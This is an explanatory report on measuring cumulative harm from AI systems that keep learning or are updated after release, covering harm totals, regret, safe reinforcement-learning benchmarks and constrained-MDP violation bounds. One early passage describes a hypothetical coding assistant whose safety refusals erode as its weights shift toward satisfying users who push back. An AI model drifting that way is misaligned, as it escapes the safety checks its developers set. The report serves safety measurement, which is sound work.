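# Measuring the harm a system does while it is still learning or being updated

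## Why testing the final version is not enough

Developers usually judge the safety of an AI system by testing one version of it, most often the one they are about to release. They treat the rate they measure, say one harmful answer in 10,000, as the rate for the system as a whole. This is reasonable if the system stays the same. An adapting system is one whose behaviour changes after release through learning, stored memory or successive updates, so people use many versions of it. If the early versions were dangerous and the last one is safe, a test of the last one will not detect any of the harm the early ones did.

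Measuring the harm such a system does therefore means adding it up over time. The addition is simple, and most of the disagreement is about what to include.

### How a released system can change

Developers usually train a large language model (the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), freeze it, evaluate it and then deploy it, as Fazl Barez describes in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). Freezing a model means no longer changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, call a system frozen if its behaviour does not adapt from one exchange or session to the next. Its answers may still vary because language models pick their words partly at random, but the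 odds of each answer to a given question are the same for every user on every day. Evaluators therefore test the same system that users later get.

A system can lose that property in three ways. The most thorough is learning from each interaction, where the weights change while the system serves its users. Barez imagines a coding assistant, CodeBot, that works like this. When CodeBot refuses a request, users sometimes push back by explaining that they are security professionals, which is often true. If the weights shift towards whatever satisfies users, CodeBot refuses less and less, without any attack or any decision by a developer. Language models mostly do not learn this way yet. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) attributes this to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose old skills as it learns new ones, and a network could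 lose its safety training in the same way.

Stored memory can change a system's answers without changing its weights. The system writes notes or files in one session and reads them in another, so two people who ask the same question may get different answers because of what each typed last month. Barez does not count this as continual learning because an operator can delete a harmful document, while nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues count it as one of several levels of continual learning. Their definition is better for adding up harm because a bad memory can hurt a user as much as a bad weight change.

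Developers also update a system by training a new version, testing it and swapping it in. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave these updates out because they want to study systems that adapt on their own. But users still meet one version after another, and the versions do not reliably get better. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports harm rates from real ChatGPT traffic for four OpenAI models in a row. An automated grader flagged disallowed hateful content in 11.4 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5, 38.0 from GPT-5.1, 17.8 from GPT-5.2 and 39.0 from GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.2 figure alone would have been a poor guide to the months before and after it.

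What counts as a new version is also unclear. Williams and colleagues found that the rates they measured often changed more within the life of one model than between that model and the next, although changes to the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation) complicate the comparison. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) notes that developers also update prompt templates, tool descriptions, memory policies and document collections without changing the weights. For counting harm, a new version begins whenever any of these changes enough to alter behaviour, and each new version ought to have a fresh safety check. An update can achieve its purpose and still invalidate the system's earlier safety claim. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that predict how their surroundings will respond to an action, separates adapting a system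 from "assurance renewal", which means finding out whether the old safety claim still holds for the changed system.

Freezing a system is not automatically the safe option. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) argues that a fixed policy (a rule for choosing actions) either degrades as the world changes or needs people to repair it, and that both carry risks. That seems right, and it is a reason to keep counting the harm a frozen system does, since the rate of harm can change even when the system's weights don't.

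### Two systems over ten weeks

Two hypothetical systems each handle one million interactions a week for ten weeks, and both end at one harm per 10,000 interactions. The steady system has that rate throughout. The improving system starts at 64 per 10,000, and its rate halves every week until it reaches 1 and stays there.

| Week | Improving system: harms per 10,000 | Harms that week | Running total | Steady system: running total |
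|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 6,400 | 6,400 | 100 |
| 2 | 32 | 3,200 | 9,600 | 200 |
| 3 | 16 | 1,600 | 11,200 | 300 |
| 4 | 8 | 800 | 12,000 | 400 |
| 5 | 4 | 400 | 12,400 | 500 |
| 6 | 2 | 200 | 12,600 | 600 |
| 7 | 1 | 100 | 12,700 | 700 |
| 8 | 1 | 100 | 12,800 | 800 |
| 9 | 1 | 100 | 12,900 | 900 |
| 10 | 1 | 100 | 13,000 | 1,000 |

A test in week ten would not distinguish between these systems, even though one has caused 13,000 harms and the other 1,000. Almost half of the 13,000 came in the first week. Failures in real systems don't halve this regularly, but harm can still be concentrated early. In the experiments in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learning by trial and error broke its safety limit in bursts when it met unfamiliar conditions, and the gap between safer and less safe methods narrowed later in training.

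The running totals come from one short sum. Multiply each version's exposure, the number of people, interactions or miles subject to it, by its harm rate, and add the results over every version served:

$$H = \sum_{k} n_k h_k$$

Here $n_k$ is the exposure of version $k$ and $h_k$ is its harm rate. In the example every $n_k$ is one million, which is an odd choice for an operator when $h_1$ is so high. Suppose instead that for the first six weeks the improving system handles only 10,000 interactions a week, and an older version with a harm rate of 1 per 10,000 handles the rest. In those weeks the improving system causes 126 harms and the older version causes 594. In the last four weeks the improving system handles all the traffic and causes another 400, for a total of 1,120. This calculation supports the staged rollouts that *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends, but it assumes that the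 system improves just as fast on a hundredth of the traffic, which is probably false if it learns from its users.

Suppose next that a regulator has set a safety limit of 5 harms per 10,000. A violation is an event or amount by which a system exceeds such a limit, and cumulative violation is all of the violations added up over the whole period. The improving system is over the limit for four weeks, by 59, 27, 11 and 3 per 10,000, which comes to 10,000 harms above what the limit allowed. In week ten its violation is zero. (The 10,000 is a "strong" total, which counts only the excesses; a "signed" total would let the good later weeks cancel some of them.)

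Regret compares the system with an alternative instead of a limit. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, a textbook on algorithms that learn as their data arrive, defines it as the learner's total loss minus the total loss of a comparator over the same rounds. The comparator is whatever one measures the learner against: often the best single choice in hindsight, but it may equally be a previous version, a human, or a sequence of choices that changes over time. With harms as the losses and $c_k$ as the comparator's harm rate, the formula is

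$$\text{Regret} = \sum_{k} n_k (h_k - c_k)$$

Measured against the steady system, the improving system's regret is 12,000 harms, an average of 1,200 excess harms a week over ten weeks. Theorists call a learner "no-regret" when its average regret per round shrinks to zero or below over time, a label that can mislead outsiders. If the improving system runs for another ninety weeks, its average falls to 120 excess harms a week, but the total is still 12,000.

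Detection delay, the time between the start of a harmful change and its discovery, determines how much of the total harm an operator could have avoided. Suppose the improving system replaced an older version with a harm rate of 1 per 10,000. An operator who notices the problem and switches back after one week prevents 5,700 of the 13,000 harms. Switching back after two weeks prevents 2,600, and after three weeks 1,100. If the rate had stayed at 64 per 10,000, each week of delay would have added 6,300 harms.

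### What to put in the sum

The formula treats all harms as equal, but they rarely are. If the improving system's harms were all rude answers and the steady system's 1,000 included ten deaths, few people would prefer the steady one. Weighting harms by severity helps, but a few disasters and many minor harms can still add up to the same total. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, show that regret has the same problem: in drug treatment, a few severe complications and many minor side effects can produce the same figure. They also prove that a learner with an optimal regret bound may keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as they become rare enough. They propose instead counting how many times the learner falls short by more than a given level of severity, for every level at once. An operator could similarly publish separate counts for minor, serious and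 fatal harms.

Reporting a total can leave a very different impression from reporting a rate, because a tiny percentage of a large user base can still be many people. In October 2025 OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* described conversations that raise concerns about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking as extremely rare. Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics program at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, put the company's estimate for psychosis and mania, 0.07% of the users active in a week, beside its chief executive's figure of 800 million weekly users. Multiplied together, they give 560,000 people a week who showed possible signs of an emergency, though the figure does not mean that ChatGPT harmed them. A total can also rise while the rate falls, because the product is growing.

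Gross harm is all the harm that occurred, 13,000 cases in the example. Net harm subtracts what the comparator would have caused, so the choice of comparator can change its sign. If the only alternative to the improving system was an overworked help desk that harms 20 people in 10,000, the help desk would have caused 20,000 harms, and the improving system caused 7,000 fewer. Compared with the steady system, it caused 12,000 more. Both net figures are correct, though a company will be tempted to publish the lower one. Net harm also hides who was harmed. In its first two weeks, the improving system caused 5,600 more harms than the help desk would have, and the people it hurt then are mostly not the people it spared in week eight.

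*The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, 2018) describes exploration, which means trying uncertain options in order to learn, as a burden that future users impose on the current one. The burden can also fall unevenly between groups at any one time, and an average will not show this. Suppose a system needs 100 trials of a doubtful option, and each trial does one unit of harm to a member of group A or three units to a member of group B. Splitting the trials evenly causes 200 units of harm. Running them all on group A causes 100, so a system that minimises total harm will do that, and group B will benefit from the knowledge without bearing any of the harm. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (Baek and Farias, 2021) gives a two-group example with this structure and proves that, under broad conditions, every policy with the least possible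 total regret is unfair in the sense that at least one group gains nothing over learning alone.

Their remedy is to maximise the sum of the logarithms of each group's gain over what it would have had by learning alone. If any group gains nothing, the sum is minus infinity, so the policy has to give every group some gain. They tested this on real records of patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies up to tenfold between people. It spread the benefits of learning more evenly across race and age groups, with a small increase in total regret. This suggests that anyone who reports a total should also report the figure for the worst-affected group.

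### What the final test is still for

After week ten, the 13,000 harms have already happened. People can still influence only future harm, which depends on the current rate and on how long the system stays in use. Suppose that from week eleven the improving system ran at half the steady system's rate, causing 50 harms a week instead of 100. It would take 240 weeks, more than four and a half years, to offset the 12,000 extra harms it caused in the first ten weeks. A company that expects to run the system for twenty years might reasonably accept that, provided the people harmed in the first month had a say in the decision.

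Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, use two examples to distinguish the harm done during learning from the quality of the final choice. In a medical trial for a severe disease, the test subjects are patients, so harm done during the trial has to count. For a cosmetics firm that tries its creams in a separate test phase, they regard only the quality of the product finally sold as relevant. They call the shortfall of the final choice simple regret and the total shortfall over the whole period cumulative regret. Keeping cumulative regret very low means rarely trying options that look bad, which leaves the learner less sure of its final choice. They prove that the tighter the guarantee on cumulative regret, the weaker the best possible guarantee on simple regret. *Optimization-Driven Adaptive Experimentation* (2024) adds the two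 together, weighting cumulative regret by the number of people in the experiment and simple regret by the number who will live with the final policy.

Another reason to test before release is that counting harms detects rare and terrible failures only after they have happened. Williams and colleagues forecast a new model's harm rates by replaying old conversations with it. OpenAI says in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that this method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure at half that frequency would still occur 2,500 times in a billion messages. To find it before users do, testers have to use prompts written to provoke it in the version about to be released.

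## Robot-learning benchmarks: counting violations during training

A simulator records every step a robot takes, so researchers can count violations throughout training. They have done this since at least 2017, and their work shows how much the total depends on what they choose to count.

The robots learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. At each step the agent (the program controlling the robot) picks an action, and the simulator works out what happens and returns a reward, a number that is higher when the robot makes progress on its task. Over millions of steps the agent shifts towards actions that earned more reward. At the start its actions are close to random, so the robot runs into nearby objects.

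A designer could discourage this by subtracting a penalty from the reward for each collision. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that nobody can tell before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If it is too small the agent learns to be unsafe, and if it is too large the agent may learn nothing. They recommend a separate signal, the cost, with its own limit. This turns the task into a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the agent seeks reward while keeping expected cost under a limit $d$:

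$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, and the sums run over one episode, a single attempt at the task. The usual way to enforce the limit is a Lagrangian method, which multiplies the cost by a penalty weight that rises while the cost is over the limit and falls while it is under. Because the weight rises only after the robot has exceeded the limit, the robot can do a lot of damage during training even if the final policy is safe.

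### Safety Gym and its cost rate

OpenAI released *Safety Gym* (2019) to compare how well algorithms avoid unsafe behavior while learning. Three simulated robots move to goals, press buttons or push boxes among danger zones, fragile vases and moving obstacles called gremlins. In the standard tasks, each step with an unsafe interaction counts as one violation. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the limit in the published experiments is 25 violations per episode.

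Ray and colleagues measured cost over the whole of training because they expected developers to start training agents in the real world. Simulators, they thought, would be too crude for problems such as interaction with people. Some earlier researchers had compared cost curves by eye, and others had counted how often an agent entered an undesired state. Ray and colleagues preferred counting, and wanted the count to cover everything the agent actually did and not just separate tests. Their measure is the cost rate, total cost divided by total steps:

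$$\rho_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} c_t$$

A robot exactly at the limit takes 25 unsafe steps per 1,000, a cost rate of 0.025. The wheeled robots trained for 10 million steps, so even a run that averaged this rate would contain 250,000 unsafe steps.

They chose a rate over a total so that they could compare runs of different lengths, but they admit that a much longer run can "average away" early harm. Suppose a robot incurs 100,000 units of cost in its first million steps and 10 units per thousand steps after that. After one million steps, its cost rate is 0.1, four times the target. After ten million, the rate is 0.019, below the target, though the total cost has risen to 190,000. They also admit that a robot whose cost varies widely can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

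Across the 18 tasks with safety limits, the Lagrangian version of PPO, a standard learning algorithm, had about a quarter of ordinary PPO's cost rate and about a quarter of its reward. Ray and colleagues think algorithms that keep no memory of past experience will always struggle to keep the cost rate low, because they have to keep having accidents to learn from them.

### CRAX and its measure of cumulative violation

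In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built a similar but much faster benchmark. Its eight tasks include steering around hazards, walking under a speed limit, crouching below a low ceiling and reaching with a jointed arm. They evaluated seven safety methods, training each for 500 million steps per task with ten seeds (separate runs from different random starting points) and a cost limit of 25 per episode. They compared violations during training for four of these methods, at the easiest difficulty level.

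Their measure takes the cost above the limit at each point in training, averages it over the whole of training and divides by the limit:

$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\max(0,\;C_k-d)}{d}$$

Here training is split into $K$ equal stretches, and $C_k$ is the average cost per episode in stretch $k$. (The published version uses an integral, which gives the same result when the stretches are short.) Suppose a robot's cost is 100, 50, 30, 20 and 15 in five stretches. The excesses over the limit of 25 are 75, 25, 5, 0 and 0, which average 21, and dividing by 25 gives 0.84. The finished robot would pass a test, because its cost is then only 15. Over 500 million training steps, or 500,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, 0.84 corresponds to 10.5 million units of excess cost. This is a strong total, since stretches below the limit don't offset those above it. A signed total, which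 lets them offset, would be 0.72.

Tomilin and colleagues also measured how early each method earned its reward, as the area under its reward curve relative to the best final result on the task. P3O, which raises its penalty while the robot is over the limit, learned most efficiently, averaging 0.59. PPOLag, the Lagrangian method from Safety Gym, averaged 0.51, and PPOPID, a variant designed to damp PPOLag's swings, averaged 0.48. P3O also had the most cumulative violation on every task but Point Circle, excluding two tasks on which no method ever exceeded the limit. Even ordinary PPO, which ignores the limit, finished under 25 on those two, so a score of zero there is weak evidence that a method is safe.

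The clearest case for measuring during training is Humanoid Velocity, in which a two-legged robot has to walk without going too fast.

| Method | Final reward | Final cost (limit 25) | Over the limit during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPOLag | 2,443 | 12.0 | Yes |
| PPOPID | 2,416 | 14.3 | Yes |
| P3O | 1,626 | 19.3 | Yes, by more than 25 on average |
| FOCOPS | 228 | 3.1 | No |

All four methods pass the final test, but three of them broke the limit during training. P3O broke it most, without producing a better walker. FOCOPS, which restricts how far each update can change the policy, stayed within the limit but barely learned the task. A robot that hardly moves will rarely break a speed limit, so violation scores should be reported with a measure of performance.

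PPOLag and PPOPID look almost the same at the end of training, but PPOPID had less cumulative violation on every task where either exceeded the limit. This is a reason to choose PPOPID, and the final results alone would not have shown it.

### Whether the formula counts the exploring robot

A robot often behaves differently in training than in a test. In training it picks its actions partly at random to explore, and researchers may switch the randomness off for the test. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) describes a test that used the policy's average action instead of a randomly drawn one. The researchers also adjusted a safety weight that they had held fixed during training, and they credit this adjustment for the lower number of safety errors in the test. Counting only the test errors would have understated the number made during training.

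The practice that Ray and colleagues warned against continues. *CAPSULE* (2026), a paper on a method for safer learning, counts violations in ten evaluation episodes after each training update. These counts are useful for showing how safe the policy was at each stage, but they leave out violations during the training episodes themselves.

Tomilin and colleagues call the cost per episode "evaluated" when they define the formula, which suggests separate tests, but they state in their list of settings that the reported costs come from the training episodes, logged once every million steps. The list is more specific, so the formula probably uses the costs the robots incur while exploring. Little could go unrecorded between log entries, because 2,048 copies of the robot train at once and each takes only about 490 of every million steps, less than half an episode on six of the eight tasks. If the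 costs came from separate tests, the published violations are probably too low.

### What the averages hide, and a limit of zero

Two robots could both score 0.5 but pose very different risks if they work near people. One might be 12.5 over the limit throughout training, while the other is 125 over for the first tenth of training and never exceeds the limit again.

Some violations disappear before the formula is applied, because $C_k$ is already an average over episodes. If half the episodes have a cost of 50 and the other half have a cost of 0, the average is 25 and the excess is zero.

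Averaging over runs with different random seeds can hide a bad run. An average of 0.1 over ten runs may mean that every run scored 0.1, or that nine scored 0 and one scored 1.0. A company that trains a robot once gets only one of those runs. Tomilin and colleagues trained each method 20 times per task to check how much the final scores varied. The typical margin of error fell from about 90% of the average with two runs to 22% with five, but on the hardest tasks it was still about 30% with 20 runs, because the agent sometimes fails to learn. On two tasks the first three runs happened to agree, which made the results look more certain than they were. They did not do the same check for violations during training, where publishing the worst run beside the average would help.

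Researchers also disagree about whether to count only the cost above the limit. A robot that incurs a cost of exactly 25 in each of 500,000 episodes accumulates 12.5 million units of cost, but its CumViol is zero, the same as a robot that incurs none. Ray and colleagues prefer to count all costs, arguing that equal sums of cost typically mean equal risk. Yet in defending limits they also argue that below some threshold a lower cost no longer makes a system meaningfully safer, which is a good argument for counting only the excess. The right choice depends on what the cost represents. Counting only the excess makes sense for a speed limit, but not for collisions, since 25 are plainly worse than none.

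In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) question whether costs should always be added up. They argue that a sum suits fuel or total exposure, because the agent can use less on one step and more on another, but suits a joint torque limit less well, because exceeding that limit is a sign that the robot's gait is deteriorating, not that it has used up an allowance.

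The obvious limit for serious injuries is zero, but the CRAX formula divides by the limit, so it is undefined there. It is also unstable when the limit is close to zero. An average excess of 5 gives a score of 0.2 when the limit is 25, and a score of 5 when the limit is 1. Leaving out the division fixes both problems. With a limit of zero, every unit of cost is excess, so the undivided formula gives the average cost per episode, which is Safety Gym's cost rate multiplied by the length of an episode.

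A zero limit also makes learning harder. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* reports that when the limit on Safety Gym tasks was 0 instead of 25, the Lagrangian methods became unstable and failed to earn a reasonable reward. Results at a limit of 25 are therefore weak evidence of how these methods would perform where no violation is acceptable.

Dividing by the limit is meant to make scores comparable across tasks, but it only partly does so. An episode lasts 200 steps in the arm-reaching task and 2,000 in Humanoid Velocity. If every episode runs to full length, a score of 0.5 means about 31 million units of excess cost in the arm-reaching task and 3 million in Humanoid Velocity.

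### Counts, rates and slopes

To count violations, someone has to decide where one ends and the next begins. *RT-Safe* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act in real time in a simulated world, can register one sustained contact as several collisions, but it counts each excursion into the road once. An agent that stays pressed against a wall might therefore look worse than one that repeatedly enters the road.

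A rate per episode avoids double counting but leaves out repeat violations within an episode. Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report the share of training episodes with at least one violation for agents learning logic puzzles such as Sudoku. On the largest ordinary Sudoku board, their method's rate was 4.3%. Ordinary PPO and its Lagrangian version were both at 100%, so the rate cannot show whether one broke far fewer rules than the other. In robot tasks, repeat violations can account for most of the harm. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle objects, reports that on one of its simulators, runs with at least one collision or unsafe contact averaged between 3.1 and 4.5 such events.

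*SafeManip* also reports the rate of violations per opportunity, meaning each occasion when a given safety rule applied. This rate ranks the dangers differently from the rate per episode, because the situations a robot meets most often are not the ones it handles worst. An engineer deciding what to fix will find the rate per opportunity more useful, but the rate per episode is closer to the harm people would experience.

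The period a rate covers also matters. The violation frequency in *CSPO* (2026) is the share of training rounds over the limit, counted only after the first 30% of training. This is a reasonable test of whether a method settles down, but it starts too late to be a good measure of harm. For the robot whose cost fell from 100 to 15, it would leave out five-sixths of the excess. *CSPO* also usefully reports how long a robot takes to get back under the limit after exceeding it, which a total does not show.

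Plotting the running total against time gives a violation curve. Its height is the harm so far, and its slope is the rate at which harm is happening now. If $V(t)$ is the total after $t$ episodes, the slope over the last $w$ episodes is

$$\frac{V(t)-V(t-w)}{w}$$

while the average since the start is $V(t)/t$. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* plots both for its agents. The slope appears there under the name "rolling violation rate", and it is the plot in which the bursts stand out.

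The average number of violations per episode since the start of training is slow to reveal a burst. In a made-up case, a robot has 900 violations in its first 1,000 episodes and 10 in every 1,000 after that, so it has 990 after 10,000 episodes. Then something changes, and it has 200 in the next 1,000. That average rises only from 0.099 to 0.108, while the rate over the last 1,000 episodes rises twentyfold, from 0.01 to 0.2 per episode. An operator watching only the average would probably miss the burst, which would delay detection.

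*Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarizes the shape of the curve with one number, the point in training by which 90% of the violations had happened. For the made-up robot before the change, that point comes about a tenth of the way through training, whereas it would come nine-tenths of the way through if the violations were spread evenly.

### How far simulated violations bear on real harm

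These benchmarks run in simulators, where nobody gets hurt. Their costs are only loosely tied to injuries, so a total cost cannot be converted into a number of injuries. Ray and colleagues describe their tasks as inspired by practical safety problems in robotics, not as exact simulations of them. Safety Gym's hazards are circles on the floor with no physical presence, and by default entering one incurs the same cost as hitting a moving obstacle. In CRAX, one robot incurs cost for putting the wrong foot on the ground.

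The amount of practice is unrealistic too. Each time step for the CRAX humanoid lasts 0.015 seconds, so 500 million steps are about 87 days of nonstop walking and falling. Putting a real humanoid through that near people would be reckless. If developers train a robot in simulation and stop its learning before they deploy it, the violations in training harm no one, and the final test is the right measure. The training totals matter for robots that keep learning after they leave the simulator. Even for those robots, the totals are better evidence of which method is likely to do less damage than of how much damage it will do.

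Errors in the simulation add to the gap. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that plan using a learned model of their surroundings. Because the model is imperfect, a plan that satisfies every limit in it can still break limits in the actual surroundings. Their method adds to the predicted violations wherever the model is uncertain. A robot trained in a simulator faces the same kind of error, which a low violation count in the simulator does not reveal.

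Evidence from physical robots is thin. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) reports 18 real-world episodes with a robot whose safety shield, a program that overrides risky actions, relied on its obstacle sensor. The robot had no collisions with the shield on and a collision rate of 27.8% with it off. It succeeded at its task 61.1% of the time either way, compared with 77.1% in simulation. The researchers attribute the drop mainly to errors in tracking the robot's position and imprecise movements. The shield's benefit carried over to the real world, but this robot had finished learning, so the trial did not measure harm during training. The sample was also very small. A robot that collides in one episode out of ten would still get through 18 without a collision about 15% of the time.

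## Learning under a safety limit: what regret bounds promise

Benchmarks measure how often a particular robot broke its limit in a particular simulator. Theorists try to prove that a learning algorithm will keep its total violation below some figure in every environment of a given kind, including ones nobody has tested. They call this guarantee a regret bound. It covers the whole learning period, but the protection it gives depends on which total it limits. The early proofs for the algorithms practitioners prefer covered only a total in which safe episodes cancel out unsafe ones.

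### The model and its two totals

The proofs use the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) from the robot benchmarks. It has a set of $S$ states, a set of $A$ actions and a fixed number of steps $H$ in each episode. At each step the agent is in a state $s$ and takes an action $a$. It receives a reward $r(s,a)$, incurs a cost $c(s,a)$ and moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and its expected reward and expected cost over an episode are

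$$V_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h)\Big], \qquad V_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} c(s_h,a_h)\Big]$$

The agent knows the states, the actions and the limit $d$, but has to learn the rewards, costs and probabilities by playing $K$ episodes. Before episode $k$ it chooses a policy $\pi_k$. The comparator is the best safe policy, the one with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost is at most $d$. Researchers measure violation in two ways:

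$$\text{signed} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V_c(\pi_k)-d\big), \qquad \text{strong} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\;V_c(\pi_k)-d\big)$$

If there are several limits, papers usually report the total for the one the agent exceeded most, so the reported figure does not combine harms under different limits.

Suppose the limit is 10, and over 1,000 episodes the agent alternates between a cautious policy with an expected cost of 5 and a risky one with an expected cost of 15. The signed total is zero, because 500 episodes at 5 below the limit cancel 500 at 5 above it. The strong total, which counts only the episodes above the limit, is 2,500. Running the policy from an episode picked at random would have an expected cost of 10, so the average looks safe even though the policy used in half the episodes exceeds the limit by 50%.

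Regret has the same weakness, because an agent that ignores the limit can earn more than the best safe policy. Suppose the best safe policy earns 101 per episode, the risky policy 112 and the cautious one 90. An agent that alternates between the risky and cautious policies is ahead by 11 in half the episodes and behind by 11 in the other half, so its signed regret is also zero. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) points out that such an agent gets a perfect score while being unsafe in every second episode.

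A signed total suits some limits. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (Germano, Stradi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of automated bidding for advertisements, where money saved in one auction is available for the next. Physical harm can rarely be offset this way, since giving one patient a very light dose of anaesthetic does not undo harm to the previous patient. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) mentions automated anaesthesia as a case where even a few severe breaches of a threshold may do irreversible harm.

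### Which algorithms got strong bounds

In *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) analysed four algorithms and proved strong bounds for the two that use linear programming, a standard way of optimising a linear quantity under linear limits. Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state, so a linear program can find the best policy that stays within the limit.

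Before each episode, both algorithms estimate the costs, rewards and probabilities from past episodes, with a margin of error around each estimate that shrinks as the agent gains experience. They then assume favourable values within those margins, find the best policy that respects the limit under those assumptions, and play it for that episode. This approach, called optimism, ensures that the algorithm never wrongly rules out the best safe policy. But it also means that the agent assumes a rarely tried action has a low cost until it has evidence to the contrary, and collecting that evidence causes some of the violations.

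The strong bound follows because every policy the agent plays respects the limit in the agent's own model. The true excess in an episode can therefore be no larger than the model's error, which shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. Adding the errors over all episodes gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\approx 2\sqrt{K}$$

so the strong total grows no faster than the square root of the number of episodes, apart from constants and logarithms. No episode earns credit for being safer than necessary.

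Linear programs get very large, however. The one in the OptCMDP algorithm has on the order of $S^2HA$ variables, which is 10,000 with 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps, but 25 trillion with a million states and the same numbers of actions and steps. A variant needs only about $SHA$ variables, but that is still 25 million for a million states, and the variant has to solve the program again in every episode.

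Most practical algorithms avoid this with the Lagrangian approach from the robot benchmarks, which puts a penalty weight on cost. Efroni and colleagues could prove only signed bounds for their two algorithms of this type. They thought the weakness came from the underlying optimisation method, which converges on average but not from one episode to the next, and they left open whether a better algorithm could achieve a bound without cancellation.

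### How a price makes the learner oscillate

A primal-dual algorithm adjusts a policy and a price $\lambda$ together. The policy moves towards whatever maximises $V_r(\pi)-\lambda V_c(\pi)$, and after each episode the price changes in proportion to the violation:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\,(V_c(\pi_k)-d)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. (A real agent uses its estimate of the cost, since it does not know the true one.)

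In the example, the cautious policy is worth $90-5\lambda$ and the risky one $112-15\lambda$, so the risky policy is better while $\lambda$ is below 2.2. Suppose the agent always plays the better policy, $\lambda$ starts at zero and the step size is 0.1. Each risky episode then raises $\lambda$ by 0.5, and each cautious one lowers it by 0.5. The agent plays the risky policy five times, until $\lambda$ reaches 2.5, and then alternates between cautious and risky episodes forever as $\lambda$ moves between 2.0 and 2.5. A step size of 0.01 eventually keeps $\lambda$ closer to 2.2, but the cost still jumps between 5 and 15, and the agent starts with more than 40 risky episodes in a row.

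Practical algorithms change the policy gradually, so it oscillates smoothly instead of jumping. The penalty on harm keeps rising while harm is above the limit, even if harm is already falling. The penalty therefore peaks when harm reaches the limit, and the policy keeps becoming more cautious than it needs to be. The penalty then falls until harm exceeds the limit again. In simulations, Müller and colleagues found that a larger step size made these oscillations faster, but no step size made them smaller.

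The best safe policy in the example tosses a coin in each episode, playing the risky policy on heads and the cautious one on tails. Its expected cost is 10 and its expected reward is 101. A fixed penalty per unit of cost is not enough to make the agent choose this mixture, because at a penalty of exactly 2.2 all mixtures of the two policies score the same, and at any other penalty one of the two policies scores best.

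Regularisation changes this with two small additions of strength $\tau$. The agent gets a bonus for keeping its policy random, measured by entropy, and the price loses a little of its value in every episode:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;(1-\eta\tau)\lambda_k+\eta\,(V_c(\pi_k)-d)\big)$$

With the bonus, the agent mixes the two policies when the price is near 2.2, and the mixture changes smoothly as the price moves. A price that is slightly too high now makes the agent slightly too cautious instead of sending the cost straight to 5. The decay damps the oscillations, and if the steps are small enough, the price and the policy both settle.

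They settle in slightly the wrong place, though. The multiplier $\lambda$ stops changing when the increase from the violation equals the decay, which happens when $V_c(\pi)-d=\tau\lambda$. With $\tau=0.1$ and $\lambda$ at about 2.2, the agent's expected cost stays at about 10.22, above the limit of 10. A smaller $\tau$ reduces the error but weakens the damping. Designers therefore have to make $\tau$ smaller the longer the agent will run, and this compromise is one reason the first bounds for regularised algorithms were weak.

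### Better bounds, 2023 to 2026

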